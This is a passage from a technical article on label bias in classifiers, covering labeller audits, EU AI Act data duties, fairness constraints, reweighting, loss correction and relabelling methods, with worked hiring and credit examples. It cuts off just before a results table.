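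The team instead estimates the standard that labellers apply, using signal detection theory. In this model, a labeller forms an impression of how bad a post is and reports it if the impression exceeds a threshold, t. Impressions of harmless and violating posts follow two normal curves of equal width, whose centres are a distance d′ apart. The error rates determine both numbers:

t = Φ⁻¹(1 − false positive rate) and d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(false negative rate),

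where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. The team then uses the share of violating posts, φ, to calculate how likely a post at the threshold is to break the rules:

implied threshold = 1 / (1 + ((1 − φ)/φ) · e^(−t·d′ + d′²/2)).

An invented example shows why this can change the verdict.

| | Group A's posts | Group B's posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share that break the rules | 20% | 50% |
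| Harmless posts reported as bullying | 4.5% | 15.9% |
| Bullying posts missed | 37.9% | 15.9% |
| Implied threshold | 50% | 50% |

The audit shows that labellers apply the same standard to both groups, reporting a post once it is more likely than not to be bullying. Stricter treatment of group B therefore doesn't explain why they report its harmless posts three and a half times as often as group A's. The labels would still count as biased under the usual definition, because the error rates depend on group, and a classifier would learn from those errors.

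Expert labels still leave some ambiguity. If labellers can barely tell one group's harmless posts from its bullying posts, d′ is low for that group, but Bakalar and colleagues say it is difficult to determine whether such posts are inherently harder to judge or the labellers care less about getting them right. The model also fails if there are three kinds of post, such as clearly harmless, clearly abusive and ambiguous. The audit will also miss any prejudices that the experts share with the labellers.

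### The duty to examine data under the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act makes part of this work a legal duty for providers of high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring and credit scoring. Providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law" (quoted in Ceccon and colleagues). They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases.

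Ceccon and colleagues complain that the EU AI Act doesn't define how providers should examine their data for bias. The requirement covers testing data, which matters for label bias because a biased test set hides the fault in the model. But a provider that examines only its existing labels can't establish that they are unbiased. A sensitivity analysis and a fresh judgement of a random sample would be much stronger evidence that the provider had examined its data seriously. Both require knowing people's groups, and Bakalar and colleagues note that internet platforms rarely collect data on race or religion. As adopted in 2024, the Act lets providers process such sensitive data under strict conditions when they need it to detect and correct bias.

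Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, Article 10 applies to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this date, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. Whether Article 10 binds a hiring firm's supplier in late 2026 therefore depends on whether that amendment has taken effect.

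## Whether fairness constraints can recover the ideal classifier

A fairness constraint limits the learner to classifiers that meet a fairness criterion on the training data. This can't raise accuracy on the observed labels, but it can raise accuracy on the ideal labels if the excluded classifiers did well on the observed labels only by reproducing the flips.

In the example with three bands of files, a flip rate of 30% leaves only 91 of group B's 200 good files with positive labels, so a learner with access to each applicant's group rejects them. Demographic parity requires the learner to accept equal numbers from the two groups, so in practice it accepts or rejects both groups' good files together. Of those 400 files, 221 have positive labels, so the learner accepts them all.

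| | Files accepted from A | Files accepted from B | Accuracy, observed labels | Accuracy, ideal labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No constraint | Strong and good | Strong | 79.6% | 79% |
| Demographic parity | Strong and good | Strong and good | 78.7% | 82% |

Equal opportunity gives the same result here.

### Blum and Stangl's theorem

Blum and Stangl prove that equal opportunity can recover the ideal classifier exactly, under these assumptions:

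- The ideal classifier accepts the same share of each group and has the same error rate, η, in both. The groups therefore have equal base rates.
- Its errors are spread evenly, so everyone it accepts has a 1 − η chance of being qualified and everyone it rejects has a chance of η.
- Every positive label in group B has the same chance, ν, of flipping to negative, and group A's labels are correct.
- The learner has unlimited data and can tell the groups apart.

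Let r be group B's share of the data. If label bias is the only fault, the learner recovers the ideal classifier when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η) > 0.

This rearranges to (1 − η)(1 − rν) > 1/2. Without the constraint, the condition was (1 − η)(1 − ν) > 1/2. The constraint replaces group B's flip rate with the average over both groups, so the flip rate at which the classifier collapses is 1/r times as high, or twice as high if the groups are the same size.

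The proof starts from the fact that uniform flips leave the ideal classifier's true positive rate unchanged. In the earlier example with η at 25%, the ideal classifier accepts 300 people from each group, including 225 of the 400 who are qualified, for a true positive rate of 56.25%. If 40% of group B's positive labels flip, 240 remain, and the classifier accepts 135 of the people who have them. Its true positive rate is still 56.25%, so the ideal classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data.

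The ideal classifier must also make fewer errors than every other classifier that satisfies the constraint. Suppose another classifier rejects some of the 300 and makes up the lost positives by accepting some of the other 700. At any flip rate, each of the 300 is three times as likely to have a positive label as each of the 700. Replacing one of the 300 therefore takes three of the 700, which adds two negatives and no positives. Because such swaps only add errors, the best alternative either rejects some of the 300 or accepts some of the 700, but not both.

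Under equal opportunity, the rival classifier must then differ from the ideal classifier by the same amount in both groups. Its error changes linearly with that difference, so the minimum must be at an endpoint, which is either the ideal classifier, a classifier that rejects everyone, or one that accepts everyone. With label bias alone, accepting everyone always has a higher error than the ideal classifier, and the inequality gives the condition under which rejecting everyone does too.

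The next table works through two cases with groups of equal size. It follows 100 people from each group whom the ideal classifier accepts.

| | η = 10%, ν = 30% | η = 20%, ν = 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive labels, group A | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Positive labels, group B | 63 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Positive labels, both groups | 153 of 200 | 88 of 200 |
| Left side of the inequality | 0.53 | −0.12 |
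| Decision under equal opportunity | Accept all 200 | Reject all 200 |

At a 30% flip rate, the fairness constraint isn't needed, because most of the 100 people from group B still have positive labels and the learner would accept them anyway. With η at 10%, the constraint helps only at flip rates between 44% and 89%. Above 89% it does harm, because the constrained learner rejects both groups, while an unconstrained one would reject only group B.

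Recovery is easiest when group B is small, because group A's correct labels then dominate the average. If group B is at most a third of the data and η is below 25%, the condition holds at every flip rate below 100%.

### Why equalised odds fails

Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates, and flipped labels distort these rates. In the hiring example, even if the features fully determine who is qualified, equalised odds rules out the perfect classifier, because the 120 mislabelled applicants in group B count as false positives.

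No classifier can separate those 120 from the 280 whose labels were not flipped, because nothing in their files differs. The constrained learner minimizes its error by accepting everyone who is qualified, plus 100 of group A's 600 unqualified applicants to match group B's apparent false positive rate of 16.7%. Those 100 acceptances are real mistakes, made to satisfy a fairness constraint measured on the wrong labels.

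If a clerk had deleted the 120 files instead, the perfect classifier would have had no false positives in either group. Blum and Stangl show that equalised odds does recover the ideal classifier from that kind of deletion, under the same condition as equal opportunity.

Requiring calibration also rules out the ideal classifier. For a yes-or-no classifier, calibration means that accepted people are equally likely to have positive labels in both groups, and likewise for rejected people. When η is 25% and the flip rate is 40%, 75% of the people the ideal classifier accepts from group A have positive labels, compared with 45% of those it accepts from group B.

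### Whether demographic parity works

Blum and Stangl call demographic parity inadequate for label bias too, but that appears to be a mistake. Their only counterexample involves people missing from the data. If half of each group is qualified but half of group B's qualified members are missing, a perfect classifier accepts a third of the remaining members of group B and half of group A, which violates parity. Flipping labels doesn't remove anyone, so a classifier that accepted 300 of 1,000 people in each group before the flips accepts the same people afterwards and still satisfies parity.

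The ideal classifier also has the lowest error under the same condition as before. A learner bound by parity must accept the same share of each group, and it starts with the people likeliest to have positive labels. Uniform flips preserve that order within each group, so the first people it accepts are those the ideal classifier would accept. It accepts all of them if more than half of them, across both groups combined, have positive labels, which again means (1 − η)(1 − rν) > 1/2. Accepting more people never lowers its error, because most of the remaining people in each group have negative labels.

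Sharma and Deshpande derive a general condition for demographic parity, which reduces to this inequality when nobody is missing from the data. The 2020 published version of Blum and Stangl's paper nevertheless keeps the original statement.

The general condition seems to fail when people are missing from the biased data. The counterexample with the missing half satisfies the condition, even though the ideal classifier fails parity there. This is probably because the derivation averages over everyone's original features, while parity on the biased data counts only the people who remain. The problem doesn't affect the result for data in which the only bias is flipped labels.

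### Meeting the criterion without recovering the classifier

Liao and Naghizadeh ask whether a classifier trained to satisfy a fairness constraint on flipped labels still satisfies it on the ideal labels. They model a firm that sees one score per person and sets a cut-off for each group.

If only group B's positive labels flip, the ideal classifier still satisfies demographic parity and equal opportunity on the recorded labels, but not equal false positive rates. If only group A's negative labels flip, it satisfies parity and equal false positive rates but generally violates equal opportunity. For example, if 180 of group A's 600 unqualified applicants are recorded as qualified, the group has 580 positive labels, and the ideal classifier accepts only 400 of those people. Its measured true positive rate is 69% in group A and 100% in group B, which violates equal opportunity. Parity is the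 only one of these constraints that the ideal classifier satisfies under both kinds of flip.

They tested this by flipping labels in the Adult income data, with women as group B, and in the German credit data, with people under 30 as group B. For each constraint, the table gives the slope of a line fitted to its violation against the flip rate. A slope near zero means the flips had little effect on the violation.

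| Constraint | Adult, B's positives flipped | Adult, A's negatives flipped | German, B's positives flipped | German, A's negatives flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic parity | −0.007 | 0.001 | −0.015 | −0.005 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.019 | 0.544 | 0.068 | 0.007 |
| Equal false positive rates | 0.059 | 0.028 | 0.187 | 0.003 |
| Equalised odds | 0.056 | 0.575 | 0.131 | 0.166 |

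The results mostly match the theory. The exception is equal opportunity in the German data, which was barely harmed when group A's negative labels were flipped. Liao and Naghizadeh attribute this to the small number of people over 30 with bad credit and to true positive rates that were already close to 100%.

A classifier can meet the criterion on the ideal labels and still make the wrong decisions. Liao and Naghizadeh prove that when group B's positive labels are flipped to negative, the constrained cut-offs rise in both groups. In the earlier test-score example, the right cut-off for everyone is 60, where applicants have a 50% chance of being qualified. With 30% flips, an unconstrained learner raises group B's cut-off to about 71. If the groups are the same size and have the same spread of scores, either parity or equal opportunity moves both cut-offs to about 64. This helps group B, but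 applicants from either group who score between 60 and 64 are wrongly rejected.

This is consistent with Blum and Stangl's exact recovery result. An applicant who scores 64 has a 59% chance of being qualified. In their model nobody's chance lies between η and 1 − η, a gap that real scores seldom have. Raising the cutoff from 50% to 59% therefore affects no one in the model as long as η is below 41%.

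Liao and Naghizadeh also used American credit scores, treating the recorded repayment rates as correct and then lowering those of black borrowers. They assumed that a default costs the lender ten times what a repaid loan earns, so it lends only to people with at least a 91% chance of repaying. A flip rate above 9% then puts every black borrower below that threshold, and in the experiment the unconstrained lender excluded the whole group at fairly low levels of bias. Every constraint they tried prevented this exclusion. Equal opportunity raised cut-offs less than parity did and also cost the lender less. Their theory predicts this for small flip rates when few members of group B are qualified.

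A firm willing to assume equal base rates and uniform flips can do better than either constraint. If 40% of group A and 28% of group B have positive labels, those assumptions imply a flip rate of 30%. Lowering the decision threshold for group B to match that rate gives the ideal decisions, including a test-score cut-off of 60 for both groups. However, equal opportunity also covers some messier cases. Blum and Stangl show that when labels are flipped and people are also missing from the data, it can still recover the ideal classifier where their simple reweighting fails.

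### Weaker assumptions

Sharma and Deshpande let the ideal classifier's error rate vary from person to person, up to a maximum δ, instead of assuming that its errors are spread evenly. They prove that the same inequality, with δ in place of η, is enough for recovery under equal opportunity. In the three-band example, the highest error rate is 35%, for the good files, so the theorem guarantees recovery up to a flip rate of 46%. Without a constraint, the learner starts rejecting group B's good files at a flip rate of 23%.

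Their proof uses the fact that the best classifier under equal opportunity applies one cut-off per group to the ideal probabilities. No applicant has an ideal probability between δ and 1 − δ, so if both cut-offs fall in that range, the decisions are the ideal ones. For evenly spread errors, they prove that the inequality is necessary as well as sufficient.

The theorem for uneven errors needs one more assumption than the paper states. Sharma and Deshpande assume equal base rates and equal acceptance rates, and conclude that the ideal classifier satisfies equal opportunity. But suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in each group are qualified and the ideal classifier accepts 500 from each. If it makes fewer errors in group A, it might accept 450 qualified people there and 350 in group B. Its true positive rates are then 90% and 70%, so equal opportunity excludes it even if no labels flip, although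 demographic parity does not.

For data without a gap in the middle, the analysis uses classifiers that may decline to decide, at a penalty of δ per person. The best such classifier declines when someone's chance of being qualified lies between δ and 1 − δ. If it satisfies equal opportunity among the people it does decide on, and the inequality holds, then an ordinary classifier trained under equal opportunity on the biased data makes the same decision about each of them. In the test-score example, this guarantees the right decision for applicants whose chance of being qualified is below 41% or above 59%, but not for those in between, who include the people harmed by the higher cut-offs.

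The most general theorem covers any distribution and any family of classifiers, such as linear ones. It still assumes equal base rates, and it requires that the ideal classifier satisfy equal opportunity and be "ε-robust", meaning that it remains the most accurate in its family after small distortions of the probabilities. Those distortions include uniform flips at a rate of up to ε, so the learner could tolerate that much bias without a fairness constraint. For label bias alone, the theorem's conditions simplify to ν ≤ ε/r, where ν is the flip rate and r is group B's share of the data. If ε is 5% and group B makes up a fifth of the data, equal opportunity raises the tolerable flip rate from 5% to 25%. In practice, nobody can check ε without the ideal labels.

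None of these extensions allows the flip rate to vary within group B. Suppose all 120 wrong labels in the three-band example fall on qualified applicants with good files. Then only 10 of group B's 200 good files have positive labels, as do 140 of the 400 good files across both groups. A learner bound by parity rejects the good files in both groups and makes 480 mistakes on the ideal labels, compared with 420 without the constraint. If recruiters are harshest on borderline applicants, as seems likely, a constraint can therefore leave the firm worse off.

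### Matching the constraint to the bias

The right constraint also depends on how the data became biased. Favier and colleagues pair each of the two equality assumptions with label bias and with selection bias, and consider whether enforcing the matching criterion on the biased data recovers the fair model.

| Assumption about the ideal labels | Label bias | Selection bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal base rates | Demographic parity moves the model in the right direction | Demographic parity overshoots |
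| Independent of group given the features | Dropping group membership may work if proxies are weak | Dropping group membership may work if proxies are weak |

The results in the top row differ because of who is in the data. Flips leave the mix of people unchanged, so a model has the same parity gap on the biased data as on fair data. Selection changes the mix. After the clerk deleted 120 of group B's qualified applicants, the ideal classifier accepted 35% of that group's remaining files and 40% of group A's. A learner that has to close this gap loses the least accuracy on the biased data by rejecting 51 of group A's applicants with good files. Applied to the real applicants, its classifier accepts 40% of group B and 35% of group A, so the constraint has created a disparity that the ideal classifier didn't have.

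This explains why most of the fairness methods in Wick and colleagues' simulations succeeded under label bias but failed under selection bias. The exception was a model whose parity gap was measured on a separate, unbiased sample of unlabeled people. A firm could do the same with a complete list of its applicants, since measuring parity requires only their features and groups.

A model can have no parity gap and still differ from the ideal classifier. In the test-score example, the two cut-offs of 64 leave no parity gap, but they reject people whom the ideal classifier accepts. Parity removes one kind of error, but the learner still has to learn everything else from biased labels. Favier and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that, under label bias and equal base rates, any model that minimises the parity gap will approach the fair distribution.

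### If the groups really differ

The main objection to these results is that they assume equal base rates. If fewer people in group B are qualified, demographic parity overcorrects. Suppose group A has the usual 200 strong, 200 good and 600 weak files, while group B has 100 strong, 100 good and 800 weak ones. Then 400 applicants in group A are qualified, compared with 275 in group B. The table shows what a learner does when 30% of group B's positive labels flip.

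| | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | Wrong decisions, ideal labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal classifier | 400 | 200 | 345 |
| No constraint | 400 | 100 | 375 |
| Equal opportunity | 270 | 200 | 384 |
| Demographic parity | 200 | 200 | 405 |

Both constraints restore group B's 100 good files, but they make the firm less accurate overall. Parity rejects all 200 of group A's good files, 130 of which belong to qualified people. Equal opportunity does less harm but still doesn't recover the ideal classifier, because it requires equal true positive rates and the ideal classifier's are 77.5% and 56%. It would avoid this problem only if the features let the ideal classifier find nearly everyone who is qualified in both groups.

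Defenders of equal base rates reply that the assumption describes the world as it would be without bias, so a gap between groups in the recorded data doesn't refute it. Favier and colleagues argue that practitioners will find it more natural to state their beliefs about a fair world and how the data became biased than to choose a fairness measure in the abstract. They add that equal base rates don't require identical groups. If men liked football more than women did, and women liked volleyball more than men did by the same amount, both sexes could still contain the same share of sports enthusiasts.

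Blum and Stangl concede that the assumption of equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings, but point to crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. This is the most convincing form of the reply, because the evidence for equal base rates comes from outside the biased labels. The Portuguese exam results support the assumption in the same way, since girls and boys pass at similar rates.

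The reply fails on the credit data. Recorded repayment rates are 76% for white borrowers and 34% for black borrowers. If the true rates were equal and the white borrowers' records were correct, 55% of the black borrowers who repaid would have to be wrongly recorded as not repaying. If those flips were uniform, no score band of black borrowers could have a recorded repayment rate above 45%. But before Liao and Naghizadeh added any bias, their lender accepted some black borrowers, which means some score bands had a recorded rate of at least 91%. Uniform flips could therefore account for at most about 3 of the 42 percentage points between the groups.

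Someone could still define the ideal label as whether a person would have repaid in a world without past discrimination. Equal base rates might then be a reasonable assumption, but the lender's losses would depend on who repays in the actual world.

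## Repairing the data or the loss function

Instead of constraining the learner, a developer can change the training data or the way the learner counts its errors.

### A weight for group B's positive labels

Blum and Stangl propose a simple repair in which each mistake on a positive example from group B counts Z times. They choose Z so that both groups have the same ratio of positives to negatives. In the hiring example, group A has 400 positive and 600 negative labels and group B has 280 and 720, so

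Z · 280/720 = 400/600, which gives Z = 1.714.

The 280 positive files then carry the weight of 480, and 480 out of 1,200 is 40%, the same base rate as in group A. For an ideal base rate π and a flip rate ν, the general formula is

Z = (1 − (1 − ν)π) / ((1 − ν)(1 − π)).

As before, a developer who assumes equal ideal base rates can infer ν from the recorded ones.

With these weights, the learner accepts an applicant when Z · q exceeds 1 − q, where q is the applicant's observed probability of a positive label. The cut-off for q is therefore 1/(1 + Z), or 36.8%. In group B, q is 0.7 times the true chance of being qualified, so applicants need a true chance above 52.6%, compared with 71.4% without the weights and 50% under the ideal classifier. In the test-score example, with a base rate of 40%, the weight lowers group B's cut-off from about 71 to 61.3, slightly above the correct 60.

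The repair isn't exact because flips distort a strong applicant's odds more than a weak applicant's, and one factor can't correct both. A factor of (1 + ν)/(1 − ν), here 1.857, would put the bar at exactly 50%. Blum and Stangl's Z equals that factor only when the base rate is 50%. At a base rate of 10%, Z would leave the bar at 57.7%.

In their own model, recovery is exact because nobody's chance of being qualified lies near the bar. They prove that recovery is exact at every flip rate below 100%, given enough data. Reweighting therefore succeeds even in the earlier case with a 90% flip rate, where equal opportunity made the learner reject everyone. With limited data, such a high rate would still be a problem. If 400 of group B's 1,000 applicants were qualified, only 40 would keep their positive labels, and reweighting would count each of them 16 times.

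The method can fail completely if the data have a second fault. Suppose 250 of each group's 1,000 applicants are qualified and their features identify them perfectly. Half of group B's positive labels flip, and two-thirds of its unqualified applicants are missing from the data. Group B then has 125 positive labels among 500 applicants, or 25%, the same as group A. Z is therefore 1 and changes nothing. Half of group B's qualified applicants have negative labels, so the learner makes no more errors by rejecting them all than by accepting them all. Equal opportunity does recover the ideal classifier here.

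A more common version, called reweighing, adjusts both groups until each has the pooled base rate, which is 34% in the hiring example. This leaves the bar at 56% for group A and 61% for group B, so it narrows the difference without removing it.

### Searching for the weights

Jiang and Nachum assume a well-meaning labeller who multiplies a group's odds by a constant, which the right weights can cancel exactly. Since the developer doesn't know that constant, their algorithm searches for it. For demographic parity, it starts with an ordinary classifier and repeats four steps:

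1. Subtract the overall acceptance rate from the group's acceptance rate.
2. Multiply the difference by a fixed step size and subtract the result from the group's multiplier, λ, which starts at zero.
3. Give the group's positive examples a weight of e^λ/(1 + e^λ) and its negative examples a weight of 1/(1 + e^λ).
4. Retrain the classifier with the new weights.

Suppose the step size is 1 and the firm's files fall into the usual three bands. The first classifier accepts 40% of group A and 20% of group B, or 30% overall, so λ becomes 0.1 for group B and −0.1 for group A. Group B's positive labels now count 1.11 times as much as its negative ones, which isn't enough to change any decision. After a second round they count 1.22 times as much. The weighted share of positive labels among group B's good files is then 50.5%, up from 45.5%, so the classifier accepts those files. It now accepts 40%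 of both groups, so the weights stop changing.

Jiang and Nachum's main theorem explains why weights can stand in for correct labels. If the labeller model holds and λ is right, then for any features x and label y,

weight · P(observed label is y, given x) = φ(x) · P(ideal label is y, given x),

where φ(x) is the same for both labels. Training on the weighted data is therefore equivalent to training on ideal labels, except that people with features x count φ(x) times.

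For example, suppose a labeller halves group B's odds. Applicants with a 90% chance of being qualified then have an 82% chance of a positive label. Weighting positives by 2/3 and negatives by 1/3 gives 0.545 and 0.061, which restores the 90% share. Their sum, φ, is 0.61. For applicants with a 10% chance, φ is only 0.35. The weighted probabilities are correct for both, but the stronger applicants count 1.7 times as much as the weaker ones. This doesn't matter if the learner is flexible enough to fit each kind of applicant separately, but a simpler learner has to compromise between them, and the unequal weighting may change that compromise.

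A second theorem shows that a flexible classifier's predictions approach the ideal probabilities as the data grow, but the guaranteed rate can be very slow. The error bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(4 + 2D)), where n is the number of examples and D the number of features. With ten features, halving the bound takes about 17 million times as much data. The rate improves if the features vary together in only a few ways.

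The theorem also assumes that the right multipliers are known. The algorithm finds multipliers that satisfy the fairness criterion, but these may not be the right ones if the labeller behaved differently. With uniform flips in the test-score example, the algorithm would stop when both groups' cut-offs reached about 64, the same cut-offs that a parity constraint produces.

In their 2019 experiments, Jiang and Nachum compared their algorithm with two older methods, one that adjusts a finished classifier's outputs and one that penalises unfairness during training. Across five datasets and four fairness criteria, their algorithm had the smallest violation in 15 of 20 comparisons. On the Adult income data, it cut the violation of demographic parity from 0.117 to 0.004, while the error rate rose from 14.2% to 16.5%. They measured error against the observed labels, so the results can't show whether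 the algorithm's predictions came closer to the ideal labels.

Jiang and Nachum tested their algorithm on handwritten digits, for which the true labels were known. They relabelled a random 20% of the training images as "2" and then required each method to predict "2" for 10% of images, the true rate. Measured against the true labels, the uncorrected classifier was 88.2% accurate, the penalty method 94.1% and their algorithm 96.2%, compared with 97.9% for a classifier trained on true labels. The algorithm relied on the true share of 2s, which is like group B's ideal base rate, and a firm would usually not know that rate.

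### Correcting the loss with known flip rates

A developer who has estimated the flip rates can correct the loss function directly, without assuming equal base rates. Let L₁ be the loss from a prediction if the person's label is positive, and L₀ the loss if it is negative. As before, positive labels flip at a rate of ν and negative ones at a rate of μ. The corrected losses are

- for an observed positive label, ((1 − μ)L₁ − νL₀) / (1 − ν − μ);
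- for an observed negative label, ((1 − ν)L₀ − μL₁) / (1 − ν − μ).

With ν = 0.3 and μ = 0, the corrected losses for positive and negative labels are (L₁ − 0.3L₀)/0.7 and L₀. A qualified applicant has a positive label 70% of the time and a negative one 30% of the time. The average corrected loss is therefore L₁ − 0.3L₀ + 0.3L₀, which is L₁, the loss on the ideal label.

If every mistake has a loss of 1 before correction, the corrected loss for someone in group B with a positive label is 1.43 if the classifier rejects them and −0.43 if it accepts them. The difference is 1.857, the same as the weight in the reweighting example. A perfect classifier has a total loss of −120 on the 280 positive labels and 120 on the mislabelled applicants, so its overall loss is zero, as it should be. A classifier that rejects everyone has a loss of 400, the number of qualified people it turns away.

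The correction can fail if a classifier memorises its training labels. In group B, such a classifier would receive the credits worth 120 without any penalty for the mislabelled applicants, so its total loss would be −120 and it would appear to be better than a perfect classifier. On files kept out of training, the classifier can't match its mistakes to individual flips, so the corrected loss is right on average. A developer can therefore use the corrected loss to choose between models even when the validation labels are biased.

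*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) applies this correction with a separate flip rate for each group. A shared rate can create a disparity. Suppose 45% of applicants with good files are qualified, instead of 65%. Without any correction, the learner rightly accepts only the strong files in both groups, despite the 30% flip rate in group B. A developer who pools the groups would estimate a flip rate of 15%, which lowers the cut-off for the observed probability to 42.5%. The observed probability for good files is 45% in group A and 31.5% in group B, so only group A's now pass. The firm would accept 400 people from group A and 200 from group B, whereas with separate rates it would accept 200 from each.

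Wang and colleagues also warn against imposing a fairness constraint without correcting for the flips. They flipped 30% of women's labels in the Adult data in both directions, left men's labels alone, and required equal true positive rates. Accuracy fell from 91.6% to 88.3% for women and from 80.4% to 73.0% for men. Blum and Stangl's more favourable result for this constraint depends on flips in one direction only. If 30% of labels in group B flipped both ways in the hiring example, only 280 of its 460 positive labels would belong to qualified people. A perfect classifier's measured true positive rate would then be 61% in group B and 100% in group A. A single rule for two otherwise identical groups could meet the constraint only by accepting qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which is no better than choosing at random.

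The proposed correction for the constraint seems to be wrong for uniform flips. It assumes that, among people with the same observed label, predictions are unrelated to the ideal label. But a good classifier accepts the mislabelled applicants because they are qualified. For the perfect classifier in the original example, the formula gives a true positive rate of 75% in group B, when the real figure is 100%. This error doesn't affect the corrected loss.

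Group-weighted peer loss, another method in the same paper, requires the developer to know only 1 − ν − μ for each group, rather than ν and μ separately. It subtracts the loss from pairing one person's features with another person's label, which removes the credit for agreeing with labels by chance, and then divides each group's result by 1 − ν − μ. The exact guarantee holds only if half of each group has a positive ideal label, which is rare in practice.

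### If the assumed rate is wrong

When 30% of group B's positive labels have flipped, the corrected loss sets the following bars at different assumed rates.

| Assumed flip rate | Chance of being qualified needed in group B | Cut-off in the test-score example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 71.4% | 70.7 |
| 10% | 64.3% | 67.1 |
| 20% | 57.1% | 63.6 |
| 30% | 50.0% | 60.0 |
| 40% | 42.9% | 56.4 |
| 50% | 35.7% | 52.9 |

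In the three-band example, any assumed rate between about 9% and 79% gives the ideal decisions, because nobody's chance of being qualified is close to the cut-off. With test scores, however, every error in the rate moves someone across the cut-off.

Adriaensen and colleagues tested a different correction that also depends on the assumed flip rate. They varied that rate on synthetic data where the true rate was 30%. Accuracy was highest when the assumed rate was correct, and small errors in the rate reduced accuracy only slightly. This makes sense because a small error affects only decisions about borderline people, whom even the ideal classifier often gets wrong. Rejecting an applicant with a 55% chance of being qualified is the right decision 45% of the time. But the rejections still fall on one group, so a firm that underestimates the rate could be nearly as accurate as possible and still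 reject too many of group B's borderline applicants.

### Changing or removing labels

Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders introduced a relabelling method called "massaging" in 2009. A model ranks everyone by their probability of a positive label. The method then relabels the highest-ranked negatives in group B as positive and the lowest-ranked positives in group A as negative, until both groups have the same base rate. In the hiring example, it changes 60 labels in each group, leaving each with 340 positives.

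Massaging suits label errors near the pass mark. Suppose the recruiters took points off group B's scores, which failed its 120 weakest qualified applicants. If the ranking is accurate, massaging changes the stronger 60 of them back to passes and changes the 60 weakest qualified applicants in group A to fails. If the groups have the same spread of scores, they end up with the same pass mark, which is somewhat higher than it should be.

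With uniform flips, massaging can change many labels without improving any decision. In the three-band example, group B's highest-ranked negatives are the 74 people with strong files and negative labels, 54 of whom are qualified. Making 60 of these 74 labels positive would correct about 44 errors and create 16 new ones. In group A, massaging would give negative labels to 60 qualified applicants with weak files. The labels would then satisfy demographic parity, but still only 45.5% of group B's good files would have positive labels. A classifier given each applicant's group would make the same decisions as before.

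Confident learning removes suspect examples instead of relabelling them. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, a model estimates the probability of each label for every case. The threshold for a label is its average estimated probability among the cases that carry it. If a case's probability for the other label exceeds that label's threshold, the method treats the case as a probable error. It then drops such cases and retrains.

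This approach can flag correct labels as errors when the people they describe are unusual. In the three-band example, a single model that knows each applicant's group and learns the observed probabilities exactly gives thresholds of 57% for positive labels and 78% for negative ones. It flags 317 files, only 54 of which have wrong labels. The others include every weak file from a qualified applicant that kept its positive label. Group B's good files have a probability of 45.5%, which is too low for their negative labels to be flagged, so the retrained classifier still rejects them.

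Zhang and colleagues' version trains a separate model on each group, has both models assess all the files, and calculates separate thresholds for each. It also limits the influence of very confident predictions on the thresholds. This lowers the thresholds, so correctly labelled cases with modest confidence, which are common in under-represented groups, are more likely to stay in the data.

In the three-band example, the model trained on group A predicts that 65% of group B's good files belong to qualified people. This is above the lowered threshold, so the model flags all 109 negative labels among those files. Only 39 of them are wrong, but removing all 109 leaves the good files with only positive labels, so the retrained classifier accepts these files. This works because group A's labels are correct and the same rule suits both groups.

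Zhang and colleagues flipped 20% or 40% of group B's positive labels in the training data of four real datasets. The next table gives test results for three of the datasets with 40% flipped. The gap is the difference in true positive rates, and "iterative reweighting" is Jiang and Nachum's algorithm.

| Method | Adult: error, gap | COMPAS: error, gap | Law school: error, gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
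| Confident learning | 21.5%, 0.16 | 32.1%, 0.19 | 22.3%, 0.31 |
| Iterative reweighting | 17.5%, 0.10 | 41.2%, 0.04 | 9.4%, 0.01 |
| Group-weighted peer loss | 18.7%, 0.11 | 41.4%, 0.08 | 11.0%, 0.06 |
| Confident learning with separate models | 17.5%, 0.09 | 30.1%, 0.16 | 9.2%, 0.08 |

The version with separate models was clearly better than ordinary confident learning. Zhang and colleagues say that it consistently has the lowest fairness violations, but iterative reweighting had smaller gaps on COMPAS and the law school data. Iterative reweighting also had an error rate of 41% on COMPAS, so it is hard to say which method is better overall.

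*GFLC* (2025) uses a graph-based method to correct labels when the chance that a label is wrong varies from person to person. The method is meant to improve the balance between performance and demographic parity.

### The legal objection to altered labels

Jiang and Nachum warn that the law may prohibit changing labels or features, because a court could regard this as training on falsified data. They attribute the point to a 2016 law review article by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst. Massaging is the clearest example of changing labels, but some constrained learners do something similar by penalising the classifier for rejecting a person with a negative label. Jiang and Nachum consider reweighting safer because it leaves every recorded label unchanged.

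Reweighting is closer to changing the data than it sounds, since doubling a file's weight has the same effect as adding a second copy of it. Setting weights by group also treats people differently by group, which may be a more serious legal problem than falsification. Replacing a label after a fair second assessment is easier to defend, because the new label records an actual judgement of that person's file.

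### Comparisons on fairer labels

The best way to compare remedies is to train them on biased labels and test them on fairer ones. Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, did this for nine methods on four real datasets and a synthetic one. They flipped up to 90% of group B's positive labels in the training data and kept the original test labels. Many of the methods became less accurate and less fair as the flip rate rose, and an ordinary logistic regression was often fairer than they were.

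Three methods stayed stable: reweighing, Jiang and Nachum's algorithm, and exponentiated gradient. Exponentiated gradient trains a series of reweighted classifiers and chooses among them at random. A version without the random choice was very unstable, so Sharma and colleagues suggested that randomness might help. Their theorems explain the stability of reweighing only when people are missing from the data, not when labels flip.

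Stability here means the results changed little as the bias grew, so a stable method could still be far from the ideal classifier. Sharma and colleagues set two of the three stable methods to satisfy equalised odds on the flipped labels, a constraint that the ideal classifier violates.

In 2026, Legast and colleagues tested eight remedies with their score penalty, using the original student results as ideal labels. Three were versions of the "reject option", which changes only low-confidence predictions, either in group B's favour or against group A, until the model meets a chosen criterion. The table summarises the results for random forests.

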